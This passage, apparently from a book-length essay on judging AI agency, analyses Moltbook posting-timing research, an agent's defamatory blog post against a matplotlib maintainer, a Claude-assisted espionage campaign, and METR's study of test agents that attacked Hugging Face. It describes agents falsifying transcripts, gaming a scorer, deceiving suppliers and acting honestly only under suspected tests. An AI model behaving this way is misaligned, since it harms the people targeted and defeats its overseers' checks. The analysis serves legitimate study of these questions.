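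A person could have typed a post about machine consciousness or told an agent to write it. An agent could also have written it unprompted, influenced by a personality file from its operator, or the topic could have come from the site itself. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous activity by looking at when accounts posted.

The method relies on the "heartbeat" cycle of OpenClaw, the open-source program that ran the agents. At set intervals, OpenClaw wakes an agent, which reads the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent would post at fairly even intervals if left to itself, but less regularly if a person prompted it at will.

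Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of zero, so its coefficient is 0. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same mean but differ from it by 3, 3 and 6 hours. The squares of these differences are 9, 9 and 36, which average 18. The square root of 18 is about 4.2, and dividing by 4 gives a coefficient of about 1.06. (Statisticians often divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of gaps, which would give 1.30.)

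Li counted posts but not comments, ignored gaps of less than a second, and left out accounts with fewer than five posts. That left 9,838 of 55,932 accounts:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

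Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8 per cent).

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no set of posts whose origin was certain, so the classification needed other support. In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li reported that the timing agreed with independent signs of human influence, such as what accounts posted and who owned them. In the revised version, dated five days later and covering more accounts, Li found no significant association between timing and either content or ownership. The main remaining check was a shutdown of the site.

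Li reports that the security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, though the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. The site reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it came back. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concluded that the human-operated agents had returned first, as one would expect if irregular timing identifies them.

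But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the few days after it, and attributes this to the heartbeat agents coming back before the human operators. The two figures cover different periods and could both be correct, but the two explanations contradict each other. The shutdown is a weak test of the method if either group coming back first would have counted as confirmation. And since every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not who decided what the agent posted.

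The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. If an agent posted exactly every 4 hours, but the shutdown made one of its twenty gaps 44 hours long, the mean gap would be 6 hours, the standard deviation about 8.7, and the coefficient of variation about 1.45. The agent would then count as human-influenced because the site had gone offline. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing this gap. If it stayed in, many accounts that posted both before the shutdown and soon after the restart would look irregular because of it.

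### Where the viral episodes began

Li traced six episodes that had attracted attention to the first account to use the relevant keywords, and compared how common each topic was before and after the shutdown:

| Episode | Coefficient of the first account | Fall in the topic's share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
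| Crustafarianism | Above 1.0 | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | 0.88 | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no episode began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the six first accounts had a timing classification, and clearly autonomous accounts made up only 15.3 per cent of the total. Four classified accounts picked at random would have included no clearly autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time.

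The declines after the restart are also hard to interpret. Talk of "my human" fell more than talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, yet Li attributes such talk to the site's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li also thought the first consciousness post, which discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, was too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but language models are trained and easily produce that kind of essay.

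Checking the sources of screenshots gave better evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared ones traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. These findings are good reason to distrust the viral stories, and they don't depend on the timing of posts.

### A schedule can carry out orders

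Even if the timing had been measured perfectly, regular posting shows only that an account runs on a schedule. An operator can write "declare humanity obsolete" in an agent's instructions and let the heartbeat trigger each post. Li's method would classify the account as autonomous because it posts regularly, although a person had ordered every post. Li concedes that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat, but this operator would be using a real one.

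Elsewhere in the paper, Li treats closely timed comments as evidence of human control. Four accounts produced about 32 per cent of the comments in the first ten days of the study. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script, even though their comments varied more than one would expect from a single operator.

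Irregular timing isn't good evidence of a person either. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that a strict rhythm is a useful sign of automation, but points out that an agent may run off schedule because someone mentioned it, a request failed, or its owner's laptop was shut. Agents can also check the forum and decide not to post. One agent, eudaemon_0, wrote comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Such patterns rule out a person typing. Lewis thinks they also rule out a human puppeteer, but a person could still have told the agent what to argue.

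Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, looked at the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period. They found that 99 acted at irregular intervals, yet most acted within minutes or seconds of their previous action. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a typical gap of about a hundredth of a second. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't directly contradict Li's percentages, but they show that software working in bursts can be very irregular without anyone prompting it.

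Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a kind of direction that timing analysis can't detect. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and carried it out. After the site redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. General advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step on the list. The people who ran the site were therefore directing much of what the agents did, whether or not the agents' owners were also directing them.

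The owners' influence varied too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* includes rules that give one agent "LIMITED autonomy" and tell it not to post when in doubt, so its caution came from a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that an operator can configure an agent to spam or manipulate, so harmful posts on Moltbook needn't reflect any intention of the agent's. To find out whether an operator did this, an investigator needs the configuration files and the messages the operator sent.

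### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In one case from February 2026, an operator published such a file. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program matplotlib, rejected code from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. In passages reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the post accused him of "insecurity, plain and simple" and of protecting "his little fiefdom" from a better programmer.

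At first, the public had little evidence. Willison (2026) concluded that the account was an OpenClaw agent because its profile had a suspicious number of crustacean emoji, which OpenClaw users favour. That was a reasonable guess about the software, but the emoji couldn't show whether the owner had asked for the attack.

The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he gave the agent very little guidance, did not tell it to write the post and did not read the post before publication. His messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." He said that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it only to act more professionally.

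He also published the agent's personality file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to call things out, but also not to be an asshole. The file doesn't mention Shambaugh or include any instruction to attack people who reject the agent's code. Shambaugh thought it was easy to see how an agent with this file would write such a post, and he believes the operator's claim that the post was unplanned.

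The operator's account is plausible, but he had an obvious reason to deny ordering an attack on a named person, and he chose which records to release. Shambaugh's judgment carries some weight because he has no reason to protect the operator, but he hadn't seen the agent's complete logs either. Those logs might be hard to assemble. The operator ran the agent on his own virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. An investigator with legal powers could ask each company for its part of the logs and check whether the operator's messages matched what he published.

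If the operator is telling the truth, he is in much the same position as the roaster. Both gave a general instruction that made the wrong more likely, but neither ordered it. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared, and missing logs don't excuse that. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy is beside the point, since the case shows that personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace, whoever starts them. He is right about the danger, but the degree of autonomy still affects whether the operator is guilty of harassment or carelessness.

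### The share of an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) used a different measure of autonomy. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002, which had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

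Anthropic could see how the group used its model, so it had much better records than anyone studying Moltbook from outside. Other people had to rely on Anthropic for the percentage. Several independent security researchers doubted that figure, and critics complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces needed to check the attack. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

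It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If a model takes a thousand small steps while a person makes five decisions, the model has done more than 99 per cent of the work by number of steps. But the five decisions may include whom to attack and whether to go further, so the person may still have directed the action.

By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and approved the important stages, so people directed the campaign whether the model did 90 per cent of the work or 40. The disputed share is relevant to technical autonomy, meaning how long the system ran without anyone intervening, and would also help in estimating how many such campaigns a small group could run at once.

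### Working out a motive at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

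OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a test of hacking skill. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their transcripts show that they recognised Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. That is fairly strong evidence that no one at OpenAI ordered the attack, since agents carrying out an order would have had no reason to describe it as outside their tasks.

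METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The order of events supports this. Many agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve properly. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found an improper way to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't solved the task in the intended way. After that, the agents mostly used the board to find ways to fool the scorer, and that work led to the attack.

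An agent that already has the answers gains little by stealing them, but it could gain a lot by finding out how the scorer checks them. The inference rests on what the agents already had, what they lacked and what they did next, as well as on what they said they wanted. It also explains why agents warned newcomers not to look at the improper answers. They were worried about a check that OpenAI had not built, so someone who knew only how the scorer really worked would have found their behaviour very hard to explain.

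Detectives infer human motives in much the same way. If a burglar ignores the jewellery and photographs the alarm system, he is probably planning to come back. In both cases, "motive" can mean just the outcome that best explains a pattern of behaviour. METR's finding doesn't establish that the agents wanted anything in a richer sense. How far a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour is a separate problem.

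The records also had gaps. The agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The three investigators could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though METR describes these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI decided what METR could see and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

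One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], organised much of the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Those 9 were acting under another agent's direction rather than a person's. So an investigator who has ruled out human orders can't assume that each agent decided for itself what to do.

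OpenAI might also have encouraged the behaviour without ordering it, if training had rewarded something similar. METR's inquiry into July's events didn't cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, but without one, an investigator may clear a developer of giving the order and miss a more serious fault in the training.

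### The drone in Libya

Weapons investigators often have no transcript. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down Khalifa Haftar's troops the year before as they retreated from forces allied with the government in Tripoli. The Kargu-2 is a small drone that can circle over an area, then dive at a target and explode. According to the panel, the weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

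The panel had not established that a robot killed people on its own initiative, although newspapers soon reported that this might have happened for the first time. The panel had evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it didn't say that one had killed anybody, and it published nothing to show that a particular drone had picked its target without a person. Its remark about programming describes what the weapon could do, and a drone that can attack without a connection can also attack with one. The manufacturer, STM, has said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. STM knows its product, but it also has an interest in how people see it. A record from the drone might settle the matter, if one survived the explosion and whoever recovered it was willing to share it.

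The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that states keep a record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and decided. States would be reluctant to hand over these records because they would reveal military secrets, so Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a state could keep the record itself and give an international body only a cryptographic hash of it.

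A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. If an attack later came under suspicion, the state would show inspectors the record, and they would calculate its hash. If it matched the hash the state had submitted, nobody had altered the record since then.

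The scheme would stop a state from inventing a human operator after a scandal, but a state that expected trouble might stage a false record beforehand. Even a genuine record wouldn't show that the operator exercised much judgement. A person who approves forty targets an hour, spending a few seconds on each, may be exercising very little. The record would at least show how long each decision took.

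Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty. The current negotiating group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement, and its mandate runs until a review conference in November 2026. Without a treaty, no international body has the power to demand records that could help show whether a person directed the action.

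A similar scheme would be much easier to set up for a purchasing agent. Whenever the roaster changed the agent's instructions or sent it a message, the software could send a hash of the text to an outside company. If the supplier later sued, the roaster could show what the agent had received and prove that nobody had altered it since. The operator of the matplotlib agent could have supported his story in the same way.

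### Who wrote the instructions

Suppose the roaster's records are complete, and they show that the agent's instructions never mentioned rival offers, nobody wrote to the agent that week, and no other agent suggested the bluff. The investigator can then say that no person ordered the lie, though the roaster may still have been careless. If the records instead contain a message from the owner telling the agent to bluff, a person directed the lie.

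Neither finding settles whether the lie was the agent's own, but a good record can provide a fact needed to apply some accounts of ownership. On Bratman's account, for example, it matters whether the agent or the roaster wrote the note about citing rival offers, and the edit history would show who wrote it.

The file itself doesn't always show who wrote a given line. The matplotlib agent's personality file contained the phrase "yours to evolve" and an instruction to update the file as the agent learned who it was. So either the operator or the agent might have written the line about not standing down, and only a history of the changes could show which. If the agent added it, the attack followed a policy that the agent had written for itself, though the history couldn't show whether writing a sentence into a file amounts to adopting a policy.

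METR describes one agent that found out about the Hugging Face attack, judged it malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal suggests that the test didn't force the other agents to join in. The agent may have responded to a moral reason that the others ignored, or small differences in what it had read, or in the random choice of words, may have led it to act differently. An investigator can't tell which from a single transcript. They would have to rerun the agent many times from the same point and see whether it still refused when the reasons for refusing changed.

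## Whether tests of behaviour can show that a machine acted for reasons

Researchers can test an agent by rerunning it with different reasons in front of it, without knowing how the model works inside. They have also tested how well machines discuss right and wrong, and have proposed testing whether a machine can produce something its makers can't explain. A machine that passes one of these behavioural tests can easily fail another.

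### Talking about right and wrong

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). Judges talk with a person and a machine about morality only, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the judges can't identify it at better than chance. They meant the test to avoid disagreements about which ethical standards are right. But a machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

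Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried simplified forms of both versions on GPT-4, without any dialogue. They used ten short descriptions of misconduct, half of them moral wrongs, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and half breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A class of 68 philosophy undergraduates explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers kept the best answers. GPT-4 had one attempt at each, limited to 600 characters.

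Then 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs. Only seven guessed that a machine had written any of them. The participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, trustworthiness and intelligence, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The overall preference was consistent but modest, with a median of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (the computer was better in every pair) to +10 (the human was better in every pair).

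After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of the participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 failed the original version of the test, though it had passed the comparative version. Most participants said they recognised the computer's answers by their word choice and length. The student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", for example, while GPT-4 wrote about a violation of the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

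Later experiments found similar preferences. Dillion and colleagues, in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), had 230 people judge answers to moral dilemmas. The participants preferred the models' answers, but were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes the models' advantage to style. If that is right, passing such a test mainly shows that people like how a model writes.

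Stahl raised an older objection in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004): the test can establish at most whether a computer can convince an observer of its moral reasoning, which reveals little about how it acts. Thomas and Hussain make the same objection in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (2023), and report that Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz do too. Arnold and Scheutz think imitation is the wrong basis for a test, because a system can deceive its judges or reason badly and still pass. They would rather have designers build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and whose behaviour reliably follows from that reasoning.

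The purchasing agent shows how serious this objection is. When asked, it says that inventing quotes is wrong, and it could explain why better than most buyers. It would do well on the comparative test and still lie to a supplier. Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends a behavioural test of this kind as a good sufficient test of whether a machine acts morally. This claim is more plausible if the behaviour tested includes what the machine does when there is money to save.

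Stahl also predicted that computers wouldn't pass the test soon, because passing requires understanding what a situation means. Pushing an old lady off the pavement may be murder if a lorry is coming, or a rescue if a reckless skater is. He argued that no algorithm can decide in advance which of the endless facts about a situation are relevant. Language models now handle such examples easily. Either they understand more than Stahl expected, or passing takes less understanding than he thought. We can't tell which from GPT-4's result, because nobody in that experiment could ask it a follow-up question.

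### Right answers and moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to tell these possibilities apart. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the proposal, drawing on one of the co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who copies a correct proof performs well without being competent.

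Language models have probably read most existing test questions, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that mislead anyone who judges by resemblance to familiar cases. One of their examples is a complicated case of artificial insemination within a family, which a careless reader might mistake for incest. They also want researchers to ask each question many times with small changes, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent system's answer should depend on whether there is a party but not on which day the lie is told.

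Some models have failed simpler checks than this. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the decision, so those decisions didn't depend only on the people in the road.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues) compared six models with philosophers and non-philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-philosophers on standard moral stories, but several did significantly worse on new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Real work resembles the second kind of story, since nothing in the purchasing agent's inbox is labelled as a moral dilemma.

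But a model can also score low because of how its answers are marked. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines MoReBench, which scores models against lists of considerations that human experts wrote for each problem. It argues that moral problems raise so many considerations that a good answer can miss many of those listed, and that some of the lists did not follow the guidelines set for them. On this reading, the same data suggest that models reason considerably better than researchers had believed.

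May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But he also says nobody has tests for it yet, so he should be about as cautious in denying competence as in ascribing it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly complain that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements.

If the purchasing agent passed a test like the one Haas and colleagues want, the investigator would know that its moral judgements follow the relevant facts, which is much of what accounts based on responsiveness to reasons require. But the investigator would have to test the emails it sends as well as its opinions, because an agent that can say exactly when bluffing is wrong could still bluff.

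### Surprising the makers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of all computers, the false quote must really have come from a person.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made a test out of this objection in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

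1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
3. The designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced it from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program called BRUTUS that wrote stories about betrayal. BRUTUS fails the test because they could explain how it wrote the stories. Deep Blue's pawn capture also fails, because Campbell and Hsu could explain it by the search they had programmed.

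Whether the purchasing agent passes depends on how much an explanation has to include. Its developers can say that the model calculated each fragment of text from the record and from numbers fixed in training, but hardly any program would pass if that were enough. They usually can't say why those numbers led to a particular sentence, so the agent would usually pass if the test required that. But they can't explain most of its commas either, so the agent would also count as having originated most of its punctuation.

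An output isn't the machine's own just because nobody can explain it, since whether it can be explained depends on what the makers know. If a test required the output to be unexplained, the agent would stop passing once researchers worked out how the model came to write the false quote, even though nothing about the agent or the email had changed. People's actions also remain their own when others can explain them, and someone who knows exactly why her brother lied about the broken window still thinks that he lied.

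Unpredictability is an even worse guide to autonomy. A roulette wheel is hard to predict but doesn't govern itself. If a woman has firm principles, her friends can be confident that she won't cheat a supplier, and her honesty is still her own. An agent that bluffed at random would surprise its makers more than one that bluffed only when bluffing was to its advantage, but there would be weaker grounds for saying that it bluffed for a reason.

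Passing the test could still be useful evidence about whether the developers directed the machine's behaviour. If they had written a rule about rival offers into the software, they could explain the false quote by pointing to it. Their failure to find any explanation makes such a rule less likely.

### Changing what a lie achieves

A more promising approach is to change the effects of an action and see whether the system still performs it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A burglar fits this definition if he would go home on learning that the safe was empty. A falling rock does not, because it would follow the same path even if the hut below it were indestructible.

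To apply the definition, an investigator changes how the world responds to an action, such as how suppliers respond to a bluff. The investigator then observes whether the system's policy, which describes what it does in each situation, changes as a result.

Suppose the roaster buys beans in lots worth 1,000 dollars. A bluff wins an 80-dollar discount half the time, so it saves 40 dollars on average. An honest request for a better price saves 20 dollars on average. The agent bluffs in 90 negotiations out of 100. Then the suppliers begin to check every claim about a rival, and bluffs stop earning discounts. The agent can read about this in a trade newsletter in its inbox, since no buyer can adapt to a change that she has no way of discovering. Two versions of the agent might react differently:

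| | Average saving from a bluff | Average saving from an honest request | Bluffs by an agent that adapts | Bluffs by an agent with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppliers check | 40 dollars | 20 dollars | 90 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| After suppliers check | 0 dollars | 20 dollars | 10 in 100 | 90 in 100 |

The first version meets the definition. It bluffed because bluffing lowered the price, at least in the sense that it mostly stopped once bluffing no longer worked. The second version produces the same kind of sentence whether or not it works, like the dog that scratches at the door out of habit. Before the suppliers started checking, nobody could have told from the emails which version was which.

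Kenton and colleagues also try to separate goals from means. Suppose an agent pursues discounts, but a surcharge now cancels each one. If the agent stops pursuing them, it wanted them only to lower the bill. If it continues, the discount itself seems to be the goal.

The result depends on what the investigator allows to adapt. A model might keep bluffing after reading the newsletter but become honest if developers retrained it in the new market. In that case the adaptation came from the training process, not from the agent that wrote to the supplier. If adaptation by the makers counted, a thermostat would also be an agent, because its engineer would have reversed the wiring if turning on the boiler cooled the house. For the purchasing agent, the more relevant experiment keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the information it can find.

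### A measure of goal-directedness

Adaptation comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measure it by how much better someone could predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. This puts a number on Dennett's intentional stance. For a single choice among *n* actions, their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, amounts to:

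$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(d\mid x)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here *U* is the supposed goal, expressed as a score for each outcome, and *π* is the system's actual policy. The action is *d*, and *x* is what the system can observe when it acts. *π*<sub>β</sub> is the policy of an imaginary system that pursues *U* with a reliability set by *β*. This system chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of *β* times that action's expected score. If *β* is zero, it chooses at random, and the larger *β* is, the more often it picks the best action. The formula finds the *β* whose policy best predicts the real system's actions, then calculates how much better that prediction is, on average, than a random guess.

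In the example of the two versions of the purchasing agent, assume that the goal is to save money and that half of their negotiations are with suppliers who check. The version that adapts chooses the more profitable option 90 per cent of the time in both markets, as does the best imaginary money-saver. With base-2 logarithms, the imaginary money-saver's advantage over guessing is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. The maximum for a choice between two actions is 1.

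Assuming that the version with the habit wants to save money improves the predictions in one market exactly as much as it worsens them in the other, so the best *β* and the score are both zero. But if the investigator had collected emails only from suppliers who don't check, both versions would have scored 0.53, and more emails from the same market wouldn't have distinguished them.

A score is always relative to a goal that somebody proposed. The habitual bluffer scores 0 for saving money but 0.53 for bluffing as often as possible. Almost any fixed pattern looks purposeful if producing that pattern can count as the goal, so the goal should concern the action's effects on the world.

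A high score doesn't show that an agent has much of a mind, either. A program with a single rule, "bluff unless the supplier checks", would score a perfect 1, well above the adaptive agent's score. The measure can support the claim that the lie served to lower the price, but it can't show that the agent understood what it was doing to the supplier.

The same method can look for moral reasons. The investigator could keep the savings constant and vary how much the lie would hurt the supplier, for example by mentioning in one set of runs that his business is close to collapse. If the agent bluffs less as the harm increases, its conduct is sensitive to the harm. But it might only have learned that desperate suppliers complain more, so the investigator should vary the risk of a complaint separately. Such experiments can exclude some selfish explanations but never all of them, and Kant took the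 same view of the shopkeeper.

### Agency relative to a frame

All of these calculations begin with choices about where the system ends, what counts as its action and which goal to test. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure agency without making such choices, which they call a reference frame. They argue that the frame determines whether a system has each of four properties that philosophers have thought essential to agency: having a boundary with its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting. For example, the purchasing agent changed its own way of bargaining only if its notes count as part of the system. Floridi and Sanders made a similar point about levels of abstraction, but Abel and colleagues argue from the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

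Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also think behaviour alone is a poor guide, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules through their activity. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class isn't enough.

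The paper's classes don't really avoid the problem. To place the purchasing agent, one has to decide whether its notes are part of its memory (Class II) or part of its rules (Class III). The paper itself puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control.

Agency can be relative to a frame and still be objective, as speed is. A passenger's speed is zero relative to her train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has comparable rules for agency. For now, an investigator who reports that the lie was goal-directed should also report where she drew the boundary and which goal she tested.

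### What the signing apes teach

In the late 1960s and 1970s, several groups of psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees. One chimpanzee, Washoe, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may just have signed that there was water and a bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first believed that Nim made sentences, but changed his mind after studying videotapes. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), which he wrote with colleagues, reported that Nim often signed when his teachers prompted him and often repeated signs they had just made.

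*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this episode with research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers didn't intend. It warns against three mistakes the ape researchers made: attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and working without a strong theory of what they were looking for.

Anecdotes mislead partly because the people who collect them leave out the other cases. Suppose the purchasing agent mentions rival offers in 2 per cent of its emails, or about ten in every 500, for no reason connected with the price. Anyone who read only those ten would probably think they had found a strategy. The supplier has only one of them, the email that cost him money.

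A prompt can also cue a machine's behaviour, as Nim's teachers cued his signs. The testers' nudges make GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker look less spontaneous. The roaster's request for good prices is also a prompt, though a much weaker one. An investigator would have to run the agent without that request to find out how much it contributed.

Better controls would meet most of the objections. The investigator should rerun the negotiation many times, say 200 times in each condition, and count the honest emails as well as the lies. In one condition a bluff could earn a discount, and in another the price would be fixed by law. A third condition would change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the supplier's logo, to show how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing relevant has changed. The people who decide which emails are deceptive shouldn't know which condition each came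 from. The investigator should also write down beforehand what result would count against the idea that the agent lies to save money. One such result would be bluffing in 60 of 200 runs when a bluff could earn a discount and in 57 of 200 when it couldn't.

These controls are much easier to run on a language model than on an ape. An engineer can return the purchasing agent to the same moment 200 times in an afternoon, with the same memories each time, which Terrace couldn't do with Nim. Even one false quote, together with the empty inbox, is enough to show that the agent can deceive a supplier, and a company deciding whether to let it write unsupervised emails may not need to know more.

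Apes presumably didn't know what their teachers hoped to prove, whereas a language model has read about AI tests and may recognise one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adjusted their behaviour to a check that they only imagined. A purchasing agent that suspects a test might negotiate honestly for all 200 runs, then go back to bluffing in its ordinary work. The investigator could guard against this by asking real suppliers to cooperate, so that the test emails come from their usual addresses and are mixed in with ordinary business.

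## What internal measurements and self-reports add

A purchasing agent that recognises a test can write honest emails until the test is over. But engineers can examine the calculations behind the emails. They can record every number the model computes, change some of them and run the same step again. Nobody can do this with a person such as the roaster, because a brain scanner shows only roughly where his blood is flowing, and researchers can't remove one of his thoughts and rerun the same morning.

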